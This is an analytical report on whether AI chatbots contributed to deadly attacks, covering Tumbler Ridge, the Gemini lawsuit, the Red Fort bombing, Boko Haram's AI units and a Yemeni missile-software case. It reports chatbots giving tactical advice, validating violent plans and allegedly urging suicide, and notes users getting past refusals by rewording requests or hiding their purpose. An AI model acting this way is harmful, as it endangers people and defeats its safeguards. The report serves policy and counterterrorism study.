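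An FBI agent alleged in a sworn complaint, summarized in CityNews' *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026), that Bryant encouraged Van Rootselaar, advised her on locations and weapons, and helped her test and broadcast a livestream. On the day of the attack, Bryant allegedly helped Van Rootselaar, who did not know how to drive, start the car she took to the school. The agent also alleged that in the last days before the attack, Bryant told Van Rootselaar she did not have to go through with it.

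A grand jury indicted Bryant on October 14 for conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). The indictment also accuses her of sending money for part of an explosive device. She has pleaded not guilty, and her trial is due to start on December 21, 2026, according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge accused co-conspirator enters not guilty plea in Seattle court*.

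The court documents do not mention ChatGPT, but Van Rootselaar's conversations with it overlap with her conversations with Bryant. In August 2025 she asked the chatbot about attacking a college campus, and that month she allegedly discussed malls, big stores and schools with Bryant. She also sent Bryant a map of a college. She told Bryant about her printed gun parts, and Bryant allegedly told the FBI that during the attack Van Rootselaar used some of the items they had discussed.

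If the allegations are true, Van Rootselaar was getting tactical advice and encouragement from a person and a chatbot at the same time, which makes it harder to attribute a particular choice to either one's influence. Bryant could allegedly send money and help run a livestream, which ChatGPT could not do, but ChatGPT could answer technical questions at any hour.

### The lawsuits and the order to release the logs

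Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, alleging that the company failed to warn the police and aided and abetted the shooting. On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. Later that month the government of British Columbia filed its own suit in California. Sharma said then that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). After her party lost the provincial election, she urged the incoming premier to continue the case.

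OpenAI also argued in court that the logs should stay secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American statute that restricts the disclosure of users' communications. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected those arguments and ordered the release of the conversations with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the press had already published much of the material.

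The ruling decides only who may read the logs, not whether OpenAI is liable. But it lends some support to the magazine's reporting, because the passages the judge agreed to redact include "tactical advice and operational guidance" about explosives or other weapons. The judge also said the user had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems. Once the logs are public, others will be able to check how often ChatGPT refused, which cannot be determined from a selection of striking excerpts.

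### The Gavalas lawsuit

The evidence suggests that in all five attacks, the person already wanted to do harm when they turned to a chatbot for help. A lawsuit filed against Google in March 2026 over the death of a Florida man, Jonathan Gavalas, alleges instead that the chatbot led him to want to do harm.

According to the lawsuit, as Mother Jones describes it, Google's chatbot Gemini exploited Gavalas's emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions. On one mission, he went armed to the area near Miami International Airport and came close to "executing a mass casualty attack". No attack took place. The suit alleges that Gemini then encouraged him to kill himself and set a countdown clock for him. Google responded that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that "unfortunately, AI models are not perfect".

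If these allegations are true, Gavalas got the idea of the mission from Gemini, so "misuse" hardly describes the case. The case is also not an ordinary failure of control, because Gemini could have done nothing at the airport without a man who believed its output.

If the attack had gone ahead and killed sixty people, it would have met all four conditions, because Gavalas was an outside user, Gemini is a foundation model, and on the family's account the model plainly contributed to what happened. Someone could still claim that no third party has *used* a model to cause mass casualties, by arguing that Gavalas followed Gemini's instructions rather than used it. Most people would find that a poor defence, which suggests that the public worries about such deaths whether or not they count as misuse.

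Some cases fall between the two extremes. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs, including one that his mother had tried to poison him. Killing her did not require technical advice, so if ChatGPT contributed, it did so by making the killing seem justified.

### What the cases share

None of the published evidence shows that a chatbot enabled an attacker to use a kind of weapon that lone attackers had not used before. The attackers used guns, a knife and home-made bombs, as the sceptics in *CTC Sentinel* would have predicted. The closest to a new method was the 3D printing in Tumbler Ridge, but hobbyists were printing gun parts years before ChatGPT existed.

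The conversations whose length is known went on for months. The Finnish boy consulted ChatGPT for almost four months, Van Rootselaar for at least eight, and Ikner for more than a year. Long conversations give a company more chances to notice a user, as OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar, but they also make the alarming messages harder to find among thousands of ordinary ones.

The four attackers whose chatbot is known all used ChatGPT, which OpenAI can monitor. This pattern may partly reflect how the evidence comes to light, since OpenAI can search its records once it has an attacker's name. The cases therefore don't show that attackers avoid open-weight models.

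In Tumbler Ridge, rewording or repeating a request was often enough to get past a refusal. The problem seems to have continued after the attack. Two months later, the Mother Jones reporter pretended to plan a mass shooting on ChatGPT and got past its occasional refusals, even after he had mentioned imitating a real killer.

The help ranged from plain facts, such as opening hours, statistics and product details, to something close to companionship. OpenAI argues that it is not responsible for the criminal use of factual information. This argument is strongest for much of what Ikner asked on the morning of the shooting. It is weaker for Van Rootselaar, because advice on escaping moderation and praise for a home-made gun part are not simply facts.

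Threat assessors worry most about the encouragement chatbots give. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots produce "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation and get it from a service that can also help them draw up a plan. Another specialist, who had seen about half a dozen recent cases, said that getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful. By his account, that feeling might push a person closer to violence even if anyone could have found the same information with a search engine.

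## Use of AI models by armed groups

Members of an armed group have comrades and commanders to encourage them, so a chatbot's encouragement probably matters less to them than it did to Ikner or Van Rootselaar. A group is more likely to want technical and tactical help, and it may have the weapons, money and people to use it.

### The Red Fort bombing

On the evening of November 10, 2025, a car exploded at a busy traffic signal near the Red Fort in Delhi. Investigators identified the driver, who died, as Umer un Nabi, a doctor who taught at a university in nearby Faridabad. This may be the deadliest single bombing in which investigators allege that a plotter used a chatbot for research.

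Published death tolls range from 11 to 16. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026), which covers the charge sheet filed by India's National Investigation Agency (NIA), gives 11, the closest to an official figure. The Indian Express' *Red Fort blast accused used AI to learn how to build IED* gives 13. Zee News' *Red Fort blast case* gives 15 civilians plus the bomber, with more than 30 people injured. Some counts may include Nabi, but that would explain a difference of only one. Later deaths among the injured might account for the rest. All the tolls are well above the three killings in the American federal definition.

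The NIA makes the allegation about ChatGPT in its 7,500-page charge sheet. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, the agency claims that Jasir Bilal Wani, whom it calls the group's "in-house engineer", looked for instructional videos on YouTube and "took assistance from the Chat GPT application" to find instructions for an explosive rocket. Wani allegedly built the rocket and tested it in a forest in Jammu and Kashmir, according to India TV's *Red Fort blast accused used AI platforms for 'terror engineering'*.

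But the weapon that killed people in Delhi was a car bomb that used a different kind of explosive. Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast Probe* describes the closest link between Wani and that bomb. Wani allegedly bought electronic parts for trigger mechanisms, partly with Nabi's money, and Nabi allegedly used one of these mechanisms in the attack. If this is true, a man who had consulted ChatGPT helped build the car bomb. However, the passages quoted in the press do not link ChatGPT to the trigger or any other part of the bomb.

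Some of the coverage blurs this distinction. The headlines in The Indian Express and Zee News refer to AI and bomb-making in general, which fairly describes the rocket, but readers could easily assume the headlines are about the bomb that exploded. Tech Against Terrorism describes AI as an operational assistant, which fits the wider plot, but the quoted passages do not support that description for the car bomb.

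The press reports do not explain how the NIA knows about the ChatGPT searches. Investigators might have found the conversations on a device, obtained them from OpenAI, or heard about them from Wani in custody. A recovered conversation would be much stronger evidence than a statement to investigators, because Indian law generally bars courts from relying on confessions to the police. Wani also allegedly showed investigators how he made the rocket device, which would establish that he had the skill but not where he learned it.

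ChatGPT was one of several sources Wani could have learned from. *Red Fort blast accused's device held jihadist texts, alleges NIA* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the charge sheet lists several extremist manuals, including instructions for making explosives. According to the NIA, the group also developed its explosives partly by trial and error.

Singh (2026), in *Red Fort blast*, reports that a special court accepted the charge sheet in late August 2026. The NIA had filed it on May 14 and added another on June 27. This early step, known in India as taking cognisance, means the judge decided that the case can proceed but did not rule on whether the allegations are true. Nine accused were in custody, and the case against Nabi will lapse because he is dead. No trial is publicly known to have tested the claim about ChatGPT.

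### Boko Haram and its rival faction

The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published Juelich's study of Boko Haram, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, on July 10, 2026. Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria that has split into two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a group known as JAS. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that conflict involving the insurgency has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s.

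Juelich spoke with 27 former members in 57 face-to-face interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She told a reporter that it is generally hard to get people to talk about the subject. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) describes how she reached the former members through almost a decade of work on the group and a lot of trust-building. Press summaries of the study do not cover how she checked what they told her.

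Juelich writes in Homeland Security News Wire that she carried out the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, but Juelich's own dates are more reliable. Most of the AI use she reports took place in 2024, so many interviewees were recalling events from one or two years earlier, which affects how far one can trust their memories.

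They named six products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Former ISWAP members said that foreign jihadists came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders to use AI, and that about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters were present in one case. Islamic State's network also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. JAS received its training through different jihadist contacts.

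Both factions then reportedly set up AI units, which had between five and 20 members according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models themselves. They passed questions to a commander or the unit, whose members consulted a model and sent back the answer. The models sometimes refused, but former members described the refusals as manageable.

According to the interviewees, the units used AI before, during and after attacks. They asked for tactical advice and for help identifying captured weapons, repairing equipment and designing explosive devices. After an attack, they used it to work out what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Others said their bombs had become more powerful, and that AI had played an important role in how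 they learned to use drones as weapons.

In the study's best-known account, trenches stopped an ISWAP motorcycle assault on a Nigerian army base, and the group's commanders then reportedly asked a chatbot how riders could jump across them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the group was trying to copy a stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight mastered the jump. A later assault reportedly crossed the trenches.

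The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) provisionally identifies the later assault as one at Kukawa on November 25, 2024, because a Nigerian article from the time describes ISWAP motorcyclists crossing trenches there. The article supports the claim that such an assault took place, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the chatbot's part in it. It doesn't mention AI, and a reporter covering the battle was unlikely to know how the attackers had prepared. Former members who wanted to boast would also have had little reason to invent an episode in which 18 of their own men died while practicing.

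Other features of the study also make it credible. Two rival factions, trained by different people, reportedly set up similar units. The accounts include specific details about subscriptions, laptops and rules about access. Repeated interviews with the same people give a researcher a chance to notice when a story changes.

The study is much weaker evidence of how much the models helped. Since the factions restricted access to the tools, some of what former members know about them is probably second-hand. A fighter might have received an order that his commander said came from AI, but he couldn't tell what the model had written or whether the commander had changed it. The claim that AI made bombs more powerful has the same problem unless it comes from someone who queried the model.

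Former members may also distort their accounts. Some may exaggerate to seem important or to please a researcher asking about AI, and others may play down their own involvement for fear of prosecution. The sample includes only people who left the group and were willing to talk, so it cannot show how often members of either faction used AI.

Even if every interviewee was honest and remembered correctly, it would be hard to separate AI's contribution from that of the foreign trainers. The jihadist networks that taught commanders to use AI have also long passed weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics between groups. If ISWAP's attacks improved after the trainers arrived, some of the improvement might have come from the trainers' own experience, or from the experience the fighters were gaining themselves.

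According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, the study says that several improvements together enabled complex operations, including coordinated drone attacks at several sites, that no single improvement could have made possible. This compares the combined improvements with any one of them alone, so it does not show that the operations would have been impossible without AI.

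If the companies could identify the accounts, they could settle some of these questions by checking the chat logs for what the users asked and how the models answered. tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, a Croatian article that relays the New York Times' reporting, gives the companies' responses. Google said it had examined the findings and concluded that Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse. Meta said the research mostly concerned older versions of its models, and Anthropic said its models were designed to refuse such requests. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply. Only Google addressed how useful the information was, and outsiders cannot check its claim without the conversations.

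The study also gives no number of deaths attributable to AI. The insurgency had been killing people for roughly two decades before its members began using chatbots, so its overall death toll doesn't show how many deaths the chatbots contributed to. The only exact death toll in the trench story is for ISWAP's own fighters. Some of the benefits that interviewees described, such as sending smaller units, mainly saved the lives of the group's members. That could still lead to more deaths among other people later, since a group that loses fewer fighters can attack more often.

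*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Most of what the interviewees described fits that prediction. Juelich's evidence strongly suggests that armed groups use AI for more than propaganda. How many more people these groups have killed because of AI is unknown.

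### Missile software in Yemen

The evidence from Yemen comes from Anthropic, the company that ran the model involved, Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes six cases of conventional-weapons work with Claude, alongside biological cases. In one of the six, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, for three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a missile family that included a hypersonic glide vehicle.

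The cell used Claude Code instead of human software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilize a missile. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through, partly because the users hid what the software was for.

The members also test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

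For guidance software to cause a death, the code has to work with the hardware, the rocket has to fly to its target, the group has to build enough rockets to use, and somebody has to fire one at people. The Yemeni cell apparently failed at the test flight, so as far as anyone knows, nobody has died as a result of Claude's help. The case is strong evidence of operational use, but it doesn't meet the casualty condition.

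That could change, since missile programmes take years and failed tests are normal. If the cell fires a working missile containing code the model wrote in 2026, the model will have contributed to any deaths long after the company closed the accounts. Investigators examining the wreckage might struggle to tell that a model wrote any of the code. Anthropic notes that governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered such work from recovered hardware and public sources. In this case, the company could see some of the development as it happened.

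The evidence of what the model did is therefore better than in Nigeria, where it depends on what people remember. But outsiders have only Anthropic's summary, and the company says its view of the wider programme was limited. Anthropic also has conflicting interests, since it might want to play down the harm done with its product or to show that its models are powerful and its investigators vigilant.

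It is also uncertain how much Claude helped. Across its weapons cases, Anthropic found that users were working on hardware they already had and understood. Claude could save them from having to find programmers, but it did not supply physical parts such as rocket motors. GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis from a research network on extremism and technology, argues that armed groups often lack trained engineers and that the cell used Claude to make up for this. That is plausible, but its description of the cell as using AI to "improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles" can only refer to an aim, because the long-range missile was still a project and the only reported test, of a smaller rocket, apparently failed.

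In the most alarming of the other five cases, a small team in Russia used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the software to select targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. The team tested it in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no attack with the drones. One Chinese user built software for planning strikes on air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, while another worked on a system for intercepting torpedoes. The remaining two cases involved Russian procurement of goods with military uses and Chinese intelligence-gathering on foreign weapons. No deaths were reported in any of the five cases.

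According to the defence news site Breaking Defense (2026), AI companies have done less to address conventional weapons than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, even though attacks with explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack. Anthropic says it has recently added automated filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### Whether insurgents and quasi-states count as third parties

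Boko Haram's factions and the alleged Delhi cell are third parties on any reasonable reading. None of the numerical thresholds in American law depends on whether the victims were soldiers, so soldiers killed in Boko Haram's war count toward them, even if they are not the victims people imagine when they hear "mass casualties". The claim would be false if ISWAP asked a chatbot how to get past a base's defences, followed its advice, and killed sixty soldiers in an assault that would otherwise have failed. No published case establishes all of those facts, but an insurgency that regularly attacks bases has many more opportunities to produce such a case than a lone gunman does.

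The Yemeni cell is harder to classify, partly because its affiliation is uncertain. Anthropic says only that it was in northern Yemen. GNET places it in Houthi-controlled territory and calls it a non-state group. Juelich, in Homeland Security News Wire, attributes the work to the Houthis. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen and have an army, although most countries do not recognize them as Yemen's government. If the cell works for them, one could describe its members as terrorists or as weapons engineers for an unrecognized state.

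The claim matters mainly for the debate over public release, so one test is how much a user would lose if no commercial model existed. A group that cannot find enough programmers would lose more than a major power with its own weapons laboratories. By that test, the Yemeni cell belongs with the third parties, whatever the Houthis' legal status. The test is limited, however, because the Houthis already had long-range missiles, largely thanks to Iran, and might have got the software from Iran too.

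The Russian and Chinese cases also differ in their ties to a state. Anthropic links the author of the air-defence software to Chinese military research institutions, so his work looks like part of a state's weapons programme. It judges that the Russian drone team was freelance, not a state entity, but the team claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence, which Anthropic could not verify. The team members would count as contractors in a government's war if the claim is true, and as private third parties building a weapon for that war on their own account if it is false.

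## How many cases and deaths there are under different definitions

Two organizations that study terrorism gave very different totals in 2026. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counted 12 incidents, of which six were completed attacks that killed 12 people. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 30 cases linked to more than 70 deaths. The larger tally has about two and a half times as many cases but nearly six times as many deaths, so some of the additional cases must be attacks with high death tolls.

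### What the two totals can contain

Tech Against Terrorism counts publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or other mass violence in which, by its account, somebody used AI as an "operational assistant". Hadley describes them in *Guardrails Under Test* as real plots or attacks, so a plot that police stopped before anyone was hurt counts. Neither description limits the region, sets a minimum amount of help from the model, or requires a court to have accepted the evidence of AI use.

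Neither publication lists the cases, and Hadley's article cites the tracker in a footnote without an address, so outsiders can identify only a few of the attacks on the list. HeadTopics names the Red Fort bombing, the Las Vegas explosion and the Pirkkala stabbing. The only victims killed in these three attacks died in the Red Fort bombing in Delhi, where published tolls range from 11 to 15, excluding the bomber. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that the driver was the only person who died in Las Vegas, so that case adds a death only if the tracker counts attackers.

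The shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge also fit Tech Against Terrorism's description and would raise the number of victims killed to between 21 and 25. Counting the four attackers who died in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Tumbler Ridge and Delhi would bring the number of deaths to between 25 and 29. More than 40 deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's total would still be unaccounted for. Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members are unlikely to be the source of these, because her study came out nine days after Tech Against Terrorism announced its total and gives no number of deaths due to AI.

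The ICCT's total of 12 dead cannot include both the Red Fort bombing in Delhi, which killed at least 11 people, and the Tumbler Ridge shootings, which killed eight. It cannot include both Red Fort and Florida State either, because those two attacks together killed at least 13. The ICCT most likely left out Red Fort. It might have looked only at Western countries, stopped counting before November 2025, or wanted better evidence than an untested charge sheet.

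The five attacks by individuals in North America and Finland killed ten victims, or 13 people counting the three attackers who died. This is close to the ICCT's figures of 12 people killed and six completed attacks. A sixth attack that killed two victims would match both figures, but other combinations could too.

The two totals differ by at least 58 deaths. If the ICCT did leave out the Red Fort bombing, that attack accounts for 11 to 15 of them, or roughly a fifth to a quarter. If Tech Against Terrorism also counts the New Orleans truck attack, which killed 14 people, and a California fire that killed 12, those two and Red Fort would together account for about two-thirds of the difference. Even adding every other attack mentioned so far, and every attacker who died, brings the total only to the low or middle fifties, so the tracker must include other deadly cases or use higher tolls for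 these attacks.

### New Orleans and the California fire

On January 1, 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. He killed 14 people and injured dozens before police shot him dead. According to the FBI, he had earlier filmed the area with Meta's camera glasses.

The glasses include an AI assistant, which may be why the attack comes up in discussions of terrorism and AI. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill on terrorists' use of generative AI. Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned terrorism in his home state of Louisiana when he praised the bill, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025).

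However, the attacker reportedly used the device for filming, which doesn't require a foundation model. He could have used a phone. Whether the attack belongs on a list depends on how the list defines AI. A survey of attack planning in Small Wars Journal (2025) covers "AI tools, including those under the generative umbrella", which is broad enough to include software other than chatbots. A loose reading of such a definition might include the New Orleans attack because of the device the attacker owned. The attack still wouldn't count against the claim about foundation models unless he had used one to prepare.

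The California fire of January 2025 raises a different problem, which is intent. The Algemeiner describes a 2025 study that counts the fire as planned with ChatGPT, and a man is accused of starting it. But a person can set a wildfire without meaning to kill anybody, and wind, terrain and the speed of an evacuation all affect how many people die. If the accused man used ChatGPT to plan the fire but did not intend any deaths, the 12 people who died would be victims of a crime committed with AI help, but the fire would not be an attack on people in the sense used here.

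### How the larger total spread

Tech Against Terrorism wrote only of cases "linked to" deaths, but news outlets that repeated its figure made stronger claims. The National reported a combined death toll and wrote that the AI industry had "already facilitated deadly attacks". It also connected the 11 AI tools to the Red Fort bombing alone, although 11 is the total across all the cases. The Czech news site Novinky.cz went further in its headline: "AI helped plan attacks. More than 70 dead confirmed" (*S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*). In the summary beneath it, the site attributes the link to Tech Against Terrorism.

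The case list gained wider attention in November 2026, when Richard Boyle asked OpenAI's Brian Fishman about it while questioning witnesses at the Southport Inquiry, according to HeadTopics. The totals were the same as in July.

The inquiry's second phase concerns how the authorities manage people fixated on violence and the internet's role in influencing them, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Checking the evidence for some thirty attacks and plots around the world would be a separate task. Fishman's answer about ChatGPT's popularity also doesn't confirm what happened in each case.

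At least one entry also presents an allegation as fact. The benchmark report, as quoted by The National, states that the Delhi group's engineer "had used ChatGPT and YouTube" to research explosives. Indian investigators made that claim in a charge sheet, which no court had accepted when the report came out.

Even if every death belongs in the total, 70 deaths over 30 cases average about 2.3 per case, below the three killings required by the US federal definition of a mass killing. The deaths are also unevenly spread, since no victims died in several known cases. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many mass-casualty attacks there have been.

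Both tallies could also be too low. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) examined a cluster of incidents from 2025 and 2026 and found that the AI involvement had gone unnoticed in nearly every one. Finding AI use depends heavily on someone checking for it, as the Las Vegas case shows. After police identified the driver, an investigator at OpenAI checked whether he had used ChatGPT, according to The Star. If he had instead run an open-weight model on his own computer, the company would have had no account to check, and his use might have come to light only if police had searched the machine.

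### What the incident databases count

Two public databases cover AI harms of every kind. Neither offers a ready-made count of attacks.

Editors at the AI Incident Database number each incident, attach press reports to it, and word disputed entries as allegations. Their entry on Florida State University, for example, records that the accused has pleaded not guilty and that OpenAI denies responsibility. The title of the Tumbler Ridge entry concerns OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the police, so a researcher who searched only for attacks planned with AI could miss the deadliest of the attacks by individuals.

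The collection is broad. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database logged incidents 1153 through 1253 over three months in 2025, including deepfake fraud, data exposures and disinformation campaigns. According to the AI Incident Database, its editors generally leave out political satire made with AI but have included an AI-generated forecast graphic that contained errors. The number of entries reflects these editorial choices and the amount of press coverage as well as the amount of harm.

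The other database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, and relies much more on software. It processes news data from a service called Event Registry and groups articles about the same event into one entry. In July 2026 it had about 16,358 entries for incidents and "hazards". One of them concerned a warning from economists and technology leaders about future job losses, not an event in which AI hurt anybody.

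The monitor also publishes summaries marked as AI-generated, with a notice that they do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. One of these, in the OECD's *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), gives the correct death toll for Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's reason for not calling the police. But the entry is dated February 21, 11 days after the attack, because the monitor picked up the news about the banned account. Anyone counting attacks by month from entry dates would need to correct for this.

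The summaries are less reliable on causes. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) states that chatbots gave extremists information "directly facilitating terrorist activities and resulting in deaths and material damage". The monitor calls the AI's role "pivotal" when explaining why this counts as an incident. That conclusion is much stronger than the one in Juelich's study from three days earlier, and the summary names no attack that a reader could check. If a news article says that terrorists used a chatbot and then killed people, software summarizing it can easily imply that the chatbot caused the deaths. Human editors can make the same mistake, but having to write "allegedly" reminds them that the claim is disputed.

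### The attacks under each definition

The table applies the American thresholds to attacks in any country. The threshold is at least three people killed under the federal definition, and more than 50 killed or seriously injured under the state AI laws. The table does not apply the state laws' other conditions or count attackers as victims.

| Attack | Victims killed | Over the US mass-killing threshold? | Over the 50-casualty threshold? | AI use confirmed or alleged? | Causal contribution shown? |
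|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trench-crossing assault, Nigeria, possibly November 2024 | Not established | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged by former members of the group | No |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | 14 | Yes | Depends on how many injuries were serious | Camera glasses; no reported use of a foundation model | No |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 0 | No | No | Confirmed by police and OpenAI | No |
| California fire, January 2025 | 12 | Yes by number, if the deaths count as killings | Not on deaths alone | Alleged | No |
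| Florida State University, April 2025 | 2 | No | No | Confirmed by chat records; the accused denies murder | No |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | 0 | No | No | Alleged in an FBI complaint; model not named | No |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | 0 | No | No | Reported from court documents | No |
| Red Fort, Delhi, November 2025 | 11–15 | Yes | Not on published figures | Alleged, for a rocket that was not the weapon used | No |
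| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 | Yes | No | Confirmed by OpenAI | No |

Tumbler Ridge, with eight victims, is the only attack with at least three deaths and confirmed use of a foundation model. Including alleged use adds the Red Fort bombing and brings the total to between 19 and 23 victims. Adding the California fire would raise it to between 31 and 35, and adding the New Orleans attack as well would raise it to between 45 and 49. The count therefore ranges from one attack to four depending on the definition, and of these four, only the Red Fort bombing has an uncertain death toll. The Nigerian assault might be a fifth, but nobody has published a reliable number of victims for it.

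At the higher threshold, no attacks with reported use of a foundation model and a known toll remain. Tumbler Ridge falls short even if every injury is treated as serious, with 35 victims dead or injured. The highest published figures for the Red Fort bombing, 15 dead and more than 30 injured, come close to the threshold without clearly reaching it. New Orleans may exceed it, but including that attack means dropping the requirement that the attacker used a foundation model.

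The last column is the same for every attack. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells 2025) found it difficult to determine what difference generative AI had made in the attacks known by September 2025. Journalists have since described much more detailed chat records, but these haven't established what the attackers would have done without a chatbot. If evidence showed that the Tumbler Ridge attack would have failed without ChatGPT, the claim that no third party has caused mass casualties with a foundation model would be false if "mass casualties" means at least three deaths, but it could still be true if the term means at least 50 casualties.

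## Whether the model made a difference to the attacks

Nobody has shown that any of these attacks would have turned out differently without a chatbot. The evidence needed to show this depends on how the chatbot is supposed to have helped. It could have supplied information, solved a problem the attacker was stuck on, saved him time, or strengthened his intention to attack.

### Four ways a model could contribute

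People usually think of a model's contribution to an attack as information. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot when a building is most crowded, and it tells him. To show that the answer made the attack deadlier, an investigator would need evidence, such as a dated note, that he had planned to come at a quieter time, and evidence that he changed his plan after reading the answer. It is harder to show that an attack would have failed without a piece of information. The attack must have depended on it, and the attacker must not have known it already or been likely to find it elsewhere. A week of failed searches before he asked the chatbot would suggest that he needed the chatbot to find it, while a manual containing the same information among his downloads would suggest that he didn't.

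A model's help is easier to trace when it solved a problem, because failures and repairs leave physical evidence. The best evidence would be a dated test in which the weapon failed, a conversation in which the chatbot found the fault, and the same correction in the weapon that police recovered. Even with that evidence, the attack would have failed without the chatbot only if the attacker had no other weapon and nobody else to ask. The gunman at Florida State University, for example, killed two people with a pistol after his shotgun failed.

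Saving time changes the outcome only if something would have happened in the time saved. Suppose a chatbot cuts preparation from two months to two days, and a week after the attack the police arrive to search the attacker's flat because of an old tip. If he had needed the full two months, they would have arrived before the attack. The evidence would be the police file as well as the chat log. If nobody was looking for the man and he had no deadline, saving the time probably only made the attack happen sooner, unless he would have lost interest during the longer wait or used the extra days to make the attack deadlier.

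If a chatbot strengthened someone's intention to attack, the attack might not have occurred without it. To show that it did, an investigator would need a record of the person wavering or giving up, then a conversation that seems to have changed his mind, and then renewed preparation. A list of his questions is not enough. In the Pirkkala stabbing, the boy asked about motives for mass killing as well as techniques, according to court documents that CNN obtained and Antena 3's *Investigație CNN* summarizes. Someone who asks about motives might be looking for a justification or trying to understand an urge that frightens him, and the answer could strengthen or weaken his intention. The boy's mental state is a competing explanation. A Finnish court convicted him of three counts of attempted murder in December 2025 but found him not criminally responsible because of his mental state, as SOFX's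 *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports.

### Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge

The Las Vegas explosion would probably have happened in much the same way without ChatGPT. The driver had years of military service, and the information he got was probably easy to find elsewhere. OpenAI said it was already public. Nothing published shows that he was stuck on a problem until ChatGPT solved it. ChatGPT may have saved him some hours of searching, but there is no sign that anyone would have stopped him in that time. His reported questions were about methods, so they give no reason to think that ChatGPT persuaded him to carry out the attack.

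ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the Las Vegas attack as an example of how chatbots have "been used to facilitate mass casualty events". According to the records, the driver got guidance from ChatGPT, but nobody else died and the injuries were minor.

In Tumbler Ridge, ChatGPT's months of praise and affirmation may have mattered more than the information it gave Van Rootselaar. Some of that information was public. Its advice on her malfunctioning magazine is the kind of help that leaves evidence, but it mattered only if she used that magazine at the school, and the authorities have not said whether she did.

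Van Rootselaar's Roblox game and the messages that got her banned from ChatGPT suggest that she was interested in mass shootings before most of these conversations. ChatGPT may still have helped move her from imagining violence to committing it, a step that many people who imagine violence never take. Bryant, the alleged accomplice, may also have influenced her.

The chat logs that a judge ordered released in December 2026 could help separate these influences. Bryant allegedly told Van Rootselaar in the days before the attack that she did not have to go through with it. The logs should show whether Van Rootselaar expressed doubts to ChatGPT in the same period, and how it responded. If she wrote that she was giving up the plan and its answers led her back to it, that would be the best evidence so far that a chatbot changed the outcome of a deadly attack. If she never wavered, ChatGPT's praise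 may have had little effect on a decision she had already made.

### The defence that the information was public

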